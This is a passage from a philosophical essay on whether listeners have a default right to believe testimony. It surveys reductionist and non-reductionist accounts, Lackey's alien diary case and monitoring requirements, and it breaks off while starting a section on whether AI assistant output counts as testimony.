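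He also explained why his earlier comparisons fail. A student who misreads a diagram may still think of a correct proof and understand it, so her warrant does not depend on seeing the diagram accurately. But Rick is relying on what Sally said, so his warrant depends on hearing her accurately. Memory preserves what a person already believed, whereas a listener has to form a new belief about what someone else has asserted. The creatures that communicate without senses might have an a priori warrant, but that does not show that humans do.

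Burge has also relaxed his requirement that the speaker, or someone earlier in the chain, know what the listener learns. He now accepts that a listener can sometimes gain knowledge even if nobody in the chain has it, as long as the chain as a whole is a good route to the truth. This brings him closer to those who accept the example of the creationist teacher.

Burge still holds the first two claims, that the Acceptance Principle is true and that it has its basis in reason, so Graham's three doubts apply to his current view as much as to his original one. He can give up the third claim without giving up the other two, because the principle could hold for all rational beings even if humans always have to use their eyes or ears to apply it.

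Burge also changed how he distinguishes entitlement from justification. He originally counted a warrant as a justification if it involved reasons that the person could access. Since 2011, he has counted it as a justification if reasons help produce or support the belief, even if the person cannot access them. These reasons are usually warranted premises from which the person infers something, though they can also be self-evident truths, such as those of simple logic.

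The change affects how we should describe unconscious judgements about speakers. Suppose the traveller notices keys in the stranger's hand, infers that he lives nearby, and believes him partly for that reason, without being aware of any of this. Under the original definition she has an entitlement, because she cannot access her reason, but under the revised one she has a justification. If the unconscious assessments that Fricker describes are inferences of this kind, they now count as justifications too.

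The default is an entitlement by either definition. A traveller who relies on it alone understands that the stranger has said the hotel is three blocks away, and then believes that it is. Her belief that he said so contributes to her warrant, but Burge does not count it as a reason, because she does not use it as a premise.

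## Social norms, functions and assurances as grounds for trust

If Graham's third doubt about Burge is right, a speaker can reason well and still lie, so a default of trust needs some other basis. Several philosophers look for one in social life, many of them in response to a problem from Paul Faulkner's *Knowledge on Trust* (2011). The problem starts from what speakers and listeners each want from a conversation.

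### Faulkner's problem

The traveller wants to know where her hotel is, but Faulkner thinks the stranger's basic interest as a speaker is to be believed, because this lets him influence what she thinks and does. The truth does not always serve that purpose, so it would suit the stranger best to have her trust and remain free to lie. Faulkner argues that a wish to inform the listener is only one of many possible explanations of a statement, though he does not claim that people usually lie. He concludes that nobody can reasonably believe a statement without some reason to think that the speaker means to inform.

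Faulkner compares the situation to the Trust Game, an economics experiment on cooperation. In Hawley's description (2012, *The Trust Game and the Testimony Game*), the first player receives £10 and may pass any of it to a second player. The experimenter quadruples whatever she passes, and the second player decides how much to send back. If she passes all £10 and he returns half of the resulting £40, both end up with £20. But if they will never meet again, he gains most by keeping the £40. If she expects this, she keeps her £10 and he gets nothing. Faulkner likens believing the stranger to passing on the £10, and having no opinion about the hotel to keeping it.

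Non-reductionists can accept a modest version of this argument, on which a listener needs extra evidence when something suggests that this particular speaker might lie. Graham (2012), in *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms*, takes Faulkner to make the stronger claim that the conflict of interests is a standing defeater, which listeners must overcome in every conversation. If so, the traveller always has a reason for doubt, and the default that non-reductionists defend never applies.

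Hawley doubts that the two games are similar enough to support this. The first player in the Trust Game must act before the second does, whereas a listener already knows that the speaker has chosen to make a statement, which may itself be a reason to trust him. Always refusing to take risks is also tolerable with money, since the player keeps £10 each time, but someone who never believed anyone would have very few beliefs.

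Faulkner (2012), in *Replies*, answers that even a volunteered statement has many possible explanations, and that ignorance is still better than error. His first answer is convincing, since the man touting for a rival hotel volunteers directions too. Hawley's second point shows that listeners must believe some people, but they could do so by choosing carefully whom to believe, as local reductionists recommend.

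Faulkner's argument has a different weakness. Even a speaker who would lie whenever it suited him will mostly tell the truth if lying rarely suits him, and few people gain anything by sending a visitor the wrong way. The possible conflict of interests is a reason to wonder about a speaker's motives, but it is less clearly a reason to think any particular speaker unreliable, which is what a defeater has to be.

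### Trust and the norm of truth-telling

Faulkner thinks that people often believe a speaker simply because they trust him, and he does not conclude that the traveller needs the evidence reductionists ask for. He distinguishes two kinds of trust. In predictive trust, a person relies on someone because she expects him to do something. In *Knowledge on Trust*, a review of Faulkner's book, Graham (2013) gives the example of leaving his keys at home because a colleague always unlocks the office before he arrives. In affective trust, a person thinks that someone ought to respond to her need and presumes that he will for that reason. The traveller presumes that the stranger can see she needs directions and will tell her the truth because she needs it. Faulkner holds that this presumption can be her reason for believing him, although it is not a belief about him and she has no evidence for it.

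He thinks it is a good reason only because social norms support it. On Graham's definition, a social norm exists when most people in a group behave in a certain way, partly because they approve of doing so, and disapprove of failing to. People also internalise norms, coming to value the behaviour for its own sake and to feel guilty when they fall short. *Knowledge on Trust* describes the relevant norm as telling the truth informatively when someone depends on you for information. *Norms of Trust* treats it as a norm of cooperating in conversation, which requires speakers not to say things they think false or lack adequate evidence for. The same paper suggests there is also a norm of believing others, since a tourist who doubts someone's word would be embarrassed to find that person watching him.

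Graham uses another experiment to show that norms can change what people do. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $100, and if the other refuses the division, neither gets anything. A purely self-interested responder would accept $1, so a proposer who expected this would offer $1. But proposers in many cultures offer about $40, and responders tend to refuse much smaller sums. The proposers' offers are only moderately good evidence of internalised fairness, because a proposer who fears a refusal has a selfish reason to be generous. The dictator game, which Hawley mentions, provides better evidence, because a substantial minority give money away even though the other player cannot refuse. Neither game tests whether people tell the truth when lying would benefit them.

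Graham accepts that norms help to explain why testimony is reliable, but he argues they make the listener's trust unnecessary. If the stranger has internalised the norm, he already wants to inform the traveller, whatever she expects of him. He would tell the truth even to someone whose brain damage had removed the emotions that go with norms and who did not care whether he was honest. Parents also tell their small children the truth because they care about them, although a toddler has no idea what speakers ought to do. So Graham thinks Faulkner's appeal to norms removes Faulkner's reason for requiring listeners to have grounds for accepting testimony.

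Faulkner replies that a social norm covers only a particular community, while his problem arises wherever people communicate. If a hearer's right to believe depended on a local norm, he argues, it would be an entitlement "in name only" and would really rest on a reductionist argument with the premise that speakers of a certain type tend to be reliable. He also thinks it is unclear when toddlers start to have knowledge in any demanding sense.

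Graham answers in his review that the reliability of nearly every human capacity depends on facts that could have been otherwise. If such dependence ruled out entitlement, people would not be entitled to trust their eyes either. This seems right, and it fits the earlier reply to Malagutti, though Faulkner is right that such a default has limits.

Edward Hinchman objects that Faulkner's own account would let people give themselves a reason to believe something just by deciding to trust. Faulkner accepts this but thinks it is harmless where norms of trust exist, and adds that the listener gains knowledge only if the speaker is trustworthy. But if two travellers have the same evidence about the stranger and only one decides to trust him, it is hard to see why her decision should put her in a better position to judge where the hotel is.

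### What listening is for

Graham's own account starts with the listener's capacities. In *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension*, Graham argues that understanding a statement normally disposes people to believe it, but that they soon learn to filter what they hear. A 16-month-old attends more to a speaker who calls a cup a dog than to one who names it correctly, and an 18-month-old may correct the mistake. By age three or four, children also consider how sure a speaker sounds.

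He argues that understanding and filtering together have the function of reliably producing true beliefs. A function, in his sense, is an effect that explains why something has persisted, as pumping blood explains why hearts have. He holds, much as Burge does, that a belief has some entitlement if it comes from a capacity that has this function and is working normally.

To show that communication has such a function, Graham adapts Coady's argument about the Martians:

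1. If every report were false, listeners would have no reason to believe reports and would stop doing so.
2. Speakers make reports largely to get listeners to believe them.
3. If nobody believed reports, speakers would therefore stop making them.
4. So reporting survives partly because some reports give listeners true beliefs, and producing such beliefs is one of its functions.

Graham takes the idea from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who argues that a linguistic device lasts only if both speakers and listeners benefit from it. Speakers can still use it to lie, but only because listeners often enough learn something true from it.

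But "often enough" may not be very often. Suppose a listener gains 10 points from a true belief and loses 2 from a false one. If a proportion p of reports are true, believing them gains an average of 10p − 2(1 − p) points, which is positive when p is more than one in six. Listeners would then do better to believe every report than to ignore them all, even if most were false. If a false belief lost them 40 points instead, p would have to exceed 0.8. So the survival of reporting guarantees mostly true reports only where mistakes are very harmful. Graham, who made a similar criticism of Burge, accepts that Coady's argument falls short in this way.

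Norms of truth-telling can help to fill this gap. They give speakers a reason to be honest even when listeners would go on listening to a fair number of lies. In his review, Graham suggests that such norms partly explain why people are entitled to believe what others tell them. (A later section uses a numerical model to show when penalties deter lying.)

On Graham's account, a listener has the default entitlement only if their capacity developed, through evolution or learning, in conditions where it reliably produced true beliefs and persisted because it did. As on Burge's account, those conditions need not still hold. But a reliable way of forming beliefs acquired by a lucky mutation would give no entitlement, since it would not yet have a function.

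### A social contract or a reliable speaker

According to Malagutti, Simion accepts Faulkner's way of setting up the problem. Simion's solution, in *Testimonial Contractarianism* (2020), is that people live under a social contract that includes norms for speech, one of which is, roughly, that people should assert only what they know. She argues that the contract makes following such norms the default for speakers, so believing what speakers assert is the default for listeners. Similarly, a driver with a green light does not first need evidence that the cross traffic will stop.

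So a contract of this kind must be in force in the environment, and people must normally keep to it. Simion's norm has the advantage of covering competence as well as sincerity. A stranger who guesses where the hotel is and honestly believes his guess hasn't lied, but he has asserted something he doesn't know.

A norm can be in force even if people often break it, as drivers break speed limits. If the traveller's entitlement requires most speakers to comply, it depends on their reliability, much as in Graham's use of norms. If it requires only that the norm be in force, she could be entitled to believe people who are usually wrong. The comparison with traffic lights is persuasive largely because drivers nearly always stop when the light is red.

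Sanford Goldberg's account, in *Relying on Others* (2010), gives the actual speaker a much larger role. Goldberg is a reliabilist: he thinks a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. Reliabilists normally look only at what happens inside the believer. Goldberg argues that when a belief comes from testimony, the process also includes whatever led the speaker to make the statement. Whether the traveller's belief is justified therefore depends on the stranger's eyesight, memory and honesty, as well as on the traveller's ability to understand him and notice trouble.

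On this view, the stranger must be reliable, but the traveller needs no evidence that he is. Suppose one stranger knows the street and another has guessed correctly, and both give her the same directions in the same manner. Her belief would be justified only if she asked the first, although she could not tell the two conversations apart. Goldberg also argues that adults protect small children from much false testimony, which helps to explain how children can form beliefs reliably while being poor judges of speakers.

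The three accounts have different implications if the traveller reaches a town where people see nothing wrong with misdirecting visitors, but happens to ask an honest man who knows the streets. On Graham's account she keeps her entitlement, because her capacities developed among truthful speakers and are working normally. On Simion's she seems to lose it, because no contract in force there covers what residents tell visitors. On Goldberg's her belief is justified, but it would not have been if she had asked one of the man's dishonest neighbours. None of the accounts requires her to know what sort of town she is in, or helps her to find out. The next section considers whether they can handle Lackey's case of a diary dropped by aliens.

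### Giving one's word

The accounts so far rely on the connection between the stranger's statement and the truth. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005), thinks this leaves out what is special about telling. The traveller could get evidence of where the stranger thinks the hotel is by secretly reading his notes. When he tells her, he also gives her his word and takes responsibility for the truth of what he says. On Moran's view, she has a reason to believe him because he has freely done so. Philosophers call this the assurance view.

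Hinchman defends a related view in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*. He distinguishes two ways a speaker can entitle a listener to believe something. The speaker can affect her evidence, for example by showing what he believes, in which case she remains responsible for the conclusion she draws. Or he can invite her to trust him.

Lackey objects to the assurance view in *Learning from Words* (2008) with a case about an eavesdropper. Ben tells Kate, in what they think is an empty office, that their boss is having an affair. Earl is secretly listening. He and Kate know the same amount about Ben and are equally good at judging what they hear, and both believe Ben, whose statement is true and well founded. Ben has given his word only to Kate, yet her belief seems no better supported than Earl's, so the assurance appears to add nothing to her warrant. Lackey concludes that the assurance view faces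 a dilemma. Either it appeals to the speaker's personal commitment to the listener, which doesn't explain why her belief is well founded, or it appeals to reliability, which makes the commitment irrelevant.

One reply is that Kate has a right that Earl lacks. Benjamin McMyler argues in *Testimony, Trust, and Authority* (2011) that someone who believes something on a speaker's authority can pass challenges back to the speaker. If someone asks Kate how she knows about the affair, she can refer them to Ben, who has made himself answerable to her. Earl has to defend his own decision to rely on what he overheard. This difference is real and explains why Kate could feel betrayed if Ben had lied. But Lackey can accept it, because it concerns who must answer for the belief and doesn't make Kate's belief more likely to be true than Earl's.

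In *A Symposium on Paul Faulkner's Knowledge on Trust* (2012), Faulkner offers a different defence. He grants that the assurance view seems limited to face-to-face conversations, but argues that the institution of testimony begins with them. On his account, people first had to value trust and trustworthiness for their own sake, and the resulting norms made speakers' behaviour regular enough for others to treat what they say as evidence. So Earl can learn from Ben's remark partly because people are generally trustworthy towards the listeners they address.

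This may well explain why eavesdropping works. But it makes assurance part of why speakers are reliable, not an extra source of warrant for the person they are addressing. Hinchman insists that trust provides no reason to believe an unreliable speaker. The stranger's willingness to vouch for his directions is therefore most useful to the traveller if people who vouch for what they say take more care over it, and a second tourist within earshot would benefit from that care just as much.

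### When a mistake would be costly

Felix Bräuer's *Looking Beyond Reductionism and Anti-Reductionism* (*Episteme*, 2018) argues that in ordinary cases, such as asking someone the time, a listener has a presumptive right to believe a speaker because the speaker is committed to an epistemic norm and the listener understands that norm. This right does not extend to situations with high practical risks, such as a surgeon consulting a colleague before a dangerous operation. There the listener needs reasons, of the kind reductionists demand, to think that this speaker is especially well qualified to provide the information.

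So the traveller may take the stranger's word about her hotel. If she were looking for a hospital for an injured friend, she would need some reason to think that he knew the area particularly well. This goes further than Fricker's remark that the consequences of error matter, because Fricker wants listeners to assess speakers even when little is at stake. It also means that the two sides disagree partly about which cases to treat as typical. Non-reductionists tend to discuss requests for directions, where a mistake usually wastes a few minutes.

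However, high risks might affect what the traveller should do without affecting what she may believe. Suppose strangers' directions are right 90% of the time, a wrong turn wastes ten minutes, and asking a second person takes two. Checking would save her at most one minute on average, so it isn't worth it when she is looking for her hotel. If a ten-minute delay could kill her friend, checking is clearly worth it. The chance that the stranger is right is 90% in both cases. A non-reductionist could therefore say that she has the same right to believe him each time, but that in an emergency she should not act on that belief without checking.

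Bräuer, like Faulkner, faces a further difficulty because he requires listeners to understand the norm. A three-year-old who believes her mother about where her grandmother was born probably doesn't know that speakers are under any such norm. If the presumptive right requires this understanding, she lacks that right, even though almost nothing is at stake.

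## When there is no evidence either way: gullibility, monitoring and the alien diary

Non-reductionists disagree about what grounds the default right to trust, but they all face the charge that such a right makes people gullible. The charge must concern listeners with no evidence about the speaker, because reductionists and non-reductionists agree about everyone else. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry remarks that it is very difficult to think of a familiar setting in which the listener knows nothing special about the speaker. Critics have therefore turned to stranger cases, the best known of which involves an alien.

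### The anonymous blogger

That entry compares the default to a computer saving a document on the current drive unless the user names another. A listener who follows such a rule does not have to find grounds for believing a speaker or search for grounds against it. According to the entry, many people would deny following the rule if asked, because it sounds like it would make them credulous.

Fricker's example of the anonymous blogger illustrates the worry. Suppose a reader sees a claim on a random website that a bridge in another country closed for repairs last spring. He doesn't know who wrote it and has no particular reason to doubt it. Under the Presumptive Right principle, he is justified in believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many reductionists find believing it clearly irresponsible and conclude that he needs positive reasons to do so.

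The example is not a clean test, though, because most people know that anyone can start a blog, that nobody has to check it, and that some bloggers want to mislead. If this is enough to show that blogs are unreliable, the reader has an undercutting defeater, and non-reductionists will also say he should not believe the claim about the bridge. If he knows instead that bloggers usually get such simple facts right, he has some evidence in this blogger's favour.

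Non-reductionists can also insist that the reader may believe the blogger. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they might regard it as a vice to be too sceptical of reports that one has no positive reason to doubt.

### Monitoring as a condition on the default

People also call someone gullible because of how she treats speakers in general. *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge* (Herbert 2025) discusses Goldberg's example of Polyanna, who thinks the best of everyone and never considers that a speaker might be lying or mistaken. Polyanna believes something Erika tells her. She has no reason to doubt Erika, but she would have believed her even if she had one. Goldberg thinks an adequate theory must count Polyanna's belief as unjustified.

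Fricker's explanation is that Polyanna fails to monitor speakers for signs of untrustworthiness. In 2006 Goldberg and David Henderson replied that non-reductionists can give the same explanation. On their version of the default, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the listener must have no defeater and must also be on the lookout for defeaters, so that she would respond if there were one. Goldberg suggests that people do this largely without noticing, by constantly comparing what they hear with what they already believe. A conflict may make them stop and think.

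Some non-reductionists do not add this condition. Burge holds that a listener loses the entitlement only when stronger reasons against the statement are available to her. On Herbert's reading, this means Burge does not require monitoring at all, so Polyanna is entitled to believe Erika.

Fricker answered Goldberg and Henderson in the same year. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that by then the dispute may have been only about whether a view with a robust duty to monitor should still be called "anti-reductionism". The question is substantive, however, because if a listener who monitors well already has the positive reasons that reductionists ask for, Goldberg and Henderson have accepted reductionism.

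The argument for this is that noticing nothing wrong is itself evidence. Suppose a listener accepts 95% of honest statements and only 20% of lies, and that half the statements she hears are honest. By Bayes's theorem, a statement that raises no suspicion in her is honest about 83% of the time. Real listeners are much worse at telling honest statements from lies. On the figures Michaelian used, the same calculation gives only 54%, which is still slightly above the 50% she started with.

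However, the listener may not be able to use this evidence. A smoke alarm makes a house safer for everyone asleep in it, but only someone who knows that it works can infer from its silence that there is no fire. Similarly, a small child might be quick to notice when a speaker contradicts himself but not know that she would notice. She meets Goldberg and Henderson's condition but has no reason to think the speaker reliable. An adult who can truthfully say "I would have noticed if something were wrong" meets the condition and has such a reason. So the two requirements, though different in principle, differ very little in practice for thoughtful adults.

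In *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, Smith argues that people cannot help forming beliefs from testimony partly on the basis of their other beliefs, memories and concepts, and takes this to be a strong reason to modify or reject anti-reductionism. But listeners may rely on background beliefs without needing them. Herbert points out that people often pull an odd face when they open a tight jar, although the face does not open it. Similarly, Perrine argues in *In Defense of Non-Reductionism in the Epistemology of Testimony* that non-reductionists do not have to find a listener who lacks evidence about speakers, because they claim only that her belief can amount to knowledge independently of whatever evidence she has.

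### Is monitoring needed at all?

Herbert argues that philosophers who care only about reliability have no good reason to require monitoring. If 90 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, someone who picks blindfolded will usually get a red one without needing to inspect each marble first. Likewise, if social norms make most speakers honest, a listener who believes everything will mostly believe truths. Polyanna's way of forming beliefs is then reliable, and a reliabilist should allow that she can know what Erika told her.

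One response is that monitoring would make Polyanna even more reliable. Herbert grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that a method can be better without being necessary for knowledge. For example, Katya remembers that she had pasta three nights ago and tells Fatima. Fatima could also have checked Katya's food journal, but she knows what Katya ate without doing so. If knowledge always required the most reliable method available, the invention of glasses that improved on normal eyesight would stop everyone without them from knowing what they saw. Herbert concludes that anyone who denies that Polyanna has knowledge must appeal to something other than reliability, such as a requirement that beliefs be rational.

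This seems right about one trusting person in an honest community, provided the honest speakers also know what they are talking about. But the community might not stay honest if everyone were like her. As Malagutti explains, Graham thinks listeners' filtering gives speakers an incentive to be truthful, since listeners often reject misleading statements. In a town full of Polyannas, a man touting for a rival hotel would win many more customers. Herbert's argument also doesn't support trusting speakers whose honesty is completely unknown.

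### The alien diary

Jennifer Lackey's counterexample to non-reductionism concerns a speaker of that kind. She published it in 2006 and again in *Learning from Words*, and Perrine quotes it at length. Sam, an ordinary man, is walking in a forest when he sees someone in the distance drop a book. He can tell from her appearance that she is an alien, but he knows nothing about her species or her planet. After she disappears, he picks up the book, which seems to be a diary in English. The first page says that tigers ate several of the aliens who came to explore Earth, and Sam believes it.

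Lackey stipulates that the book is in fact a diary, the language is English, the report is true and its author is reliable. Sam has no rebutting defeater, because he has no evidence that the explorers escaped the tigers, and no undercutting defeater, because he has no evidence that these aliens lie or make mistakes. The Presumptive Right principle therefore implies that he is justified.

Lackey thinks Sam's belief is plainly irrational. For all Sam knows, deception or what we would call psychosis is normal in the alien's society. Alien "diaries" might be what we would call science fiction. The language might even be "Twenglish", which looks exactly like English but uses the negation sign to affirm things. Sam cannot tell any of these possibilities apart from the diary being accurate, so his belief is true only by luck.

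The mere possibility that an author is lying is not evidence that she is, and the traveller's stranger might be lying too. Such possibilities seem more serious in Sam's case because he has no experience of aliens to set against them. Lackey argues that this is a lack of positive reasons. Non-reductionists could count that lack as a defeater and so agree that Sam should not believe the diary, but they would then be conceding that listeners need positive reasons.

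Some objections concern only the details of the example. Perrine notes that diaries contain many things besides factual reports, and that Martin Kusch questions whether Sam may regard the alien as a person capable of testimony. Perrine thinks Lackey could easily repair the example, for instance by making the book a captain's log. Lackey also has a spoken version, in which George meets an alien in the forest who says, in what sounds like English, that she had oranges for breakfast. Malagutti considers this version stronger because it has fewer distracting features.

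A more serious question is whether Sam lacks evidence. According to Malagutti, Lackey regards her sceptical possibilities as no less likely than the possibility that the aliens are reliable and speak English. Suppose Sam is undecided about the tigers, and that the diary's author gets such things right 90% of the time. The diary leaves Sam's probability at 0.5 if he thinks English and Twenglish equally likely, but raises it to 0.86 if he thinks English nineteen times as likely.

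There is some reason to think the book is in English. An alien exploring Earth could have learned English from people, whereas it would be an extraordinary coincidence if another planet had a language that matched it in everything except negation. But this is a positive reason, so although it helps to show that Sam's belief is reasonable, it doesn't show that he could do without such reasons. It also leaves open whether the author is honest and whether the book is fiction.

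### Replies that let Sam believe the diary

Some non-reductionists reject Lackey's verdict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this response and a comparison from Green, in which someone suddenly finds herself in an unfamiliar place and seems to see objects through a window. She has no reason to think that the window isn't a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. If she may believe her eyes without ruling that out, Green asks, why may Sam not believe the diary?

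The comparison is helpful, but the woman at the window has used her eyes all her life and only her surroundings are new, whereas Sam's source of information is itself new to him. In that respect he is more like BonJour's clairvoyant, who has no evidence that his power works.

Burge's account offers a more developed defence of Sam. Perrine reports that Kusch sides with Burge in holding that Sam has a defeasible entitlement to his belief. Malagutti develops this defence using the spoken version of the case, in which the alien says something that George understands and presents it as true. On Burge's view, this is a sign of a rational source, even if the source is an alien, and George may presume that the source is truthful until he has evidence to the contrary. The alien has no obvious reason to lie about her breakfast. She might be hiding that orange juice is the only thing that can harm her,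 but nothing suggests that she is.

Burge's account also answers the worry about Twenglish. He holds that people in a position to understand a speaker may presume they understand what they seem to understand. They have to interpret her words only when something gives them grounds for doubt. Malagutti compares Lackey's possibilities to the hypothesis that an evil demon is deceiving our senses. We cannot rule out that hypothesis, but most philosophers do not think we must do so before trusting what we see.

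This answer is consistent if Burge is right about reason, but it depends on the claim that reason has the function of presenting truth to others, which Graham gave good grounds to doubt. It also requires us to accept that Sam's belief is well founded, which many people will find as hard as Lackey does.

### Perrine's defeater

Perrine agrees with Lackey that Sam does not know about the tigers, but argues that non-reductionists can explain why. He thinks Sam has a normative defeater, a doubt that he ought to have. It arises from a combination of two facts:

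- Sam realises that the diary comes from an alien, and he has no evidence about whether alien testimony is reliable.
- He has a great deal of experience of testimony, so he knows many ways in which it can go wrong.

Sam also knows from this experience that most of these failures are unlikely when the speaker is human. He cannot use it to dismiss them when the speaker is an alien, so he ought to be in doubt. Perrine removes the two facts one at a time to show that both are needed. In one variant, Sam finds the book without seeing who dropped it and reasonably assumes that its author is human. In the other, Sam is a four-year-old who recognises the alien from television but doesn't yet know how testimony can go wrong. Perrine holds that Sam gains knowledge from the diary in both variants. Since the four-year-old also has no evidence that aliens are reliable, a lack of such evidence cannot be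 a defeater by itself.

Learning more can take away a person's right to believe something, which is how defeaters normally work. A child can therefore know something that a better-informed adult cannot. Perrine says that adults face higher standards because they know more about testimony. He also thinks his reply is compatible with Burge's Acceptance Principle, which gives Sam an entitlement but leaves open what would defeat it.

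Malagutti objects that Perrine treats good and bad experience differently. Sam's experience of lies, mistakes and truth-telling all comes from human beings, yet Perrine applies only the experience of lies and mistakes to aliens. When Malagutti put this to him, Perrine replied that people learn from one another that testimony *can* go wrong in certain ways, and these possibilities apply to any speaker. What they learn about how *often* it goes wrong applies only to human beings. Similarly, we know a lot about which foods nourish people, but we can't assume that the same foods would nourish an alien.

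This answers the charge of unequal treatment well, although Malagutti also asks why the generalisations should cover human beings rather than some wider or narrower group. His stronger objection is that if adults know how testimony can go wrong, that knowledge threatens their belief in any speaker, and only favourable experience removes the threat. Adults would then always need favourable experience, which is very close to what reductionists say.

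Perrine can reply that the experience only protects a warrant that comes from somewhere else, a role he distinguishes from adding support. But this distinction has little effect on what an adult listener must have before she believes someone. In practice, Perrine's view is close to the one the Stanford entry attributes to Fricker's 1995 review, on which adults need positive reasons and young children do not.

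### Simion, Goldberg and Graham

Simion argues briefly that Sam is not entitled to believe the alien. Her social contract binds members of society, and the alien is not a member, so nothing gives the alien a motive to follow our norms of assertion. Malagutti replies that Simion must explain when a listener can treat someone as a member. If listeners may presume that speakers are members, Sam may presume that the alien is one. If they need evidence of membership, they need positive reasons. Simion could say that being an alien counts against membership, but Malagutti thinks Simion would have no independent reason for saying so.

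Goldberg has not replied to Lackey, so Malagutti constructs a reply for him. Goldberg's account requires the speaker to be reliable, and the alien is. But it also requires the listener to be justified in relying on the speaker. On this account, listeners may normally rely on speakers because both recognise certain standards for making statements. Sam has no reason to think the alien recognises them. According to Malagutti, Goldberg must either treat this as a lack of evidence, as reductionists do, or extend the expectation of shared standards to aliens without argument.

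The monitoring condition might give Goldberg a better answer. Lackey herself says that the listener has no reason to think that signs of sincerity and competence are the same on the alien's planet as on Earth. If a nervous alien turned green or hummed, George would not know what it meant. He may therefore lack the sensitivity to defeaters that Goldberg and Henderson require, which would be a lack of ability rather than of evidence.

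This answer has two weaknesses. George could still notice if the alien contradicted herself or said something he knew to be false, and this is the main kind of checking Goldberg has in mind. The experiments on lie detection also suggest that people are not much better at telling when human strangers are lying. If George has no right to believe the alien because he monitors her poorly, the traveller might have no right to believe the man who gives her directions.

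Graham's most natural reply is that Sam has some entitlement. Sam's ability to understand and filter statements developed among people who mostly told him the truth, and it is working normally when he reads the diary. Malagutti objects that even if assertion has the function of producing true beliefs, nobody could know without evidence that alien assertions fulfil it, since aliens might have very different social norms. But Graham's account bases entitlement on how the listener's own capacities developed, so Sam does not need to know anything about alien norms. Graham also allows that a belief can have some justification but not enough, so he could say that the diary gives Sam some reason to believe in the tigers, but that Sam should wait for more.

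### Does background information lead back to reductionism?

Malagutti draws a general conclusion from these replies. Apart from Burge's, he thinks, they all rely on background information about human beings, and this commits their defenders to a pattern of reasoning that Faulkner found in Hume:

1. This is testimony from a human being.
2. Testimony from human beings has proved credible.
3. So this testimony is credible.

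Step 2 has no established counterpart for aliens, so the reasoning gives Sam no support. Malagutti argues that if this is why the default does not cover the diary, the default depended on a record of reliability all along. For this reason, he thinks only an a priori account like Burge's can defend non-reductionism.

The argument is convincing against Perrine, because Perrine's adult listener has to use her own experience to hold off doubts. It is weaker against accounts on which social facts ground the default right to trust without the listener having to reason from them. Simion, for example, can say that the right exists only where a suitable contract is in force. Sam then lacks the right, even without a defeater, because he has no such contract with the alien. The traveller can have the right without evidence that her stranger is party to a contract.

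Such a reply has a price. The Presumptive Right principle covers all speakers, so a philosopher who restricts the default to some of them has to give up the principle as it stands. Malagutti anticipates the restriction and calls it a cheap way to save the view. He adds that Fricker's theory would then be more attractive, because a single rule requiring positive reasons covers human beings and aliens alike. This is an advantage of her theory, but her rule has trouble with the three-year-old who believes her mother. A restricted default handles the child and the diary, though it does not help a listener who cannot tell which side of the boundary a speaker is on. (The next section asks where AI systems fall.)

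### Lackey's and Greco's middle positions

Lackey does not conclude from the diary that reductionism is true. She thinks that reductionists put all the work on the listener and non-reductionists put it all on the speaker, when both have to contribute. The speaker's reliability connects the belief with the truth, and the listener's reasons make it rational for her to hold it. As Malagutti sets out her view, a listener knows something from testimony, or believes it with justification, only if:

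- she believes it on the basis of what the speaker's testimony says;
- the testimony is reliable or otherwise a good guide to truth;
- she is a reliable or properly functioning recipient of testimony;
- the environment is suitable for receiving reliable testimony;
- she has no undefeated defeater;
- she has appropriate positive reasons for accepting the testimony.

Sam meets every condition except the last. The traveller can meet it quite easily, because her reasons do not have to justify her belief by themselves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they need only make it not irrational for her to rely on the stranger. She chose someone who seems local and asked a question a local could answer, which is probably enough. Lackey also cites psychological studies to argue that even very young children can appreciate such reasons.

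The view captures much of what seems right in the earlier arguments, but it leaves open how modest the reasons may be. If the diary's good English makes it slightly more likely to be accurate, Lackey must explain why Sam does not have a modest reason too. Reductionists will also dislike a consequence of the condition on the speaker. Suppose the traveller chooses a shopkeeper with an excellent reputation who, unknown to anyone, has recently begun to confuse left and right. The traveller has done everything a careful listener could, but on Lackey's account her belief is not justified.

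John Greco's middle position starts from a dilemma. If knowledge from testimony requires good evidence from the listener's own experience, some cases that should count as knowledge will not. If it does not require this, some cases will count that should not. Greco's solution, which Malagutti summarises, is that testimony serves two purposes. It brings new knowledge into a community, and it passes on knowledge that the community already has. Listeners need positive reasons only when the knowledge is new to the community.

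For example, a newspaper editor who receives a tip from an unknown caller should check it before printing it, but once the paper has established the story, her colleagues can repeat it to one another without checking it again. On this view, Sam needs positive reasons because the diary comes from outside his community, while the three-year-old doesn't because her mother is passing on something the family already knows.

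Simion counts this position as a moderate form of anti-reductionism, while Malagutti calls it a hybrid because it has no single standard for all testimony. He prefers a unified theory because it would be simpler, but that is a weak objection to a hybrid if Greco is right that every unified theory gives the wrong answer in some cases.

It is harder to say who belongs to a community. The traveller and the stranger share a language and perhaps a country, but she has only just arrived in his city. She may take his word for where the hotel is if they belong to the same community, but otherwise she needs evidence that he is reliable. Greco could say that membership is simply a fact, but then she may be unable to tell which standard applies to her. If he instead requires her to have evidence that the stranger is a member, she needs a positive reason before she can use the more generous standard.

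## Whether AI output is testimony, and which grounds for default trust apply to it

Suppose the traveller finds nobody to ask, so she types her question into an AI assistant on her phone. It answers that the hotel is three blocks down the road. She understands the answer, has no reason to doubt it and knows nothing about the system. If a stranger had given her the same directions, non-reductionists would say she was entitled to believe him. Whether they should say the same about the assistant depends on whether its answer is testimony and whether the reasons for trusting people by default apply to it.

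### The testimony gap

The answer counts as testimony only if a machine can offer something as true, or if somebody does so through the machine. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that machines can't do this:

1. To assert something is to act, and to take on responsibility for defending what one has asserted.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their output is not testimony.

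The first premise comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. Someone who says that a wire is made of copper commits herself to its conducting electricity, to its not being aluminium, and to acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but does not grab a favourite toy and run, does not understand what the words mean.

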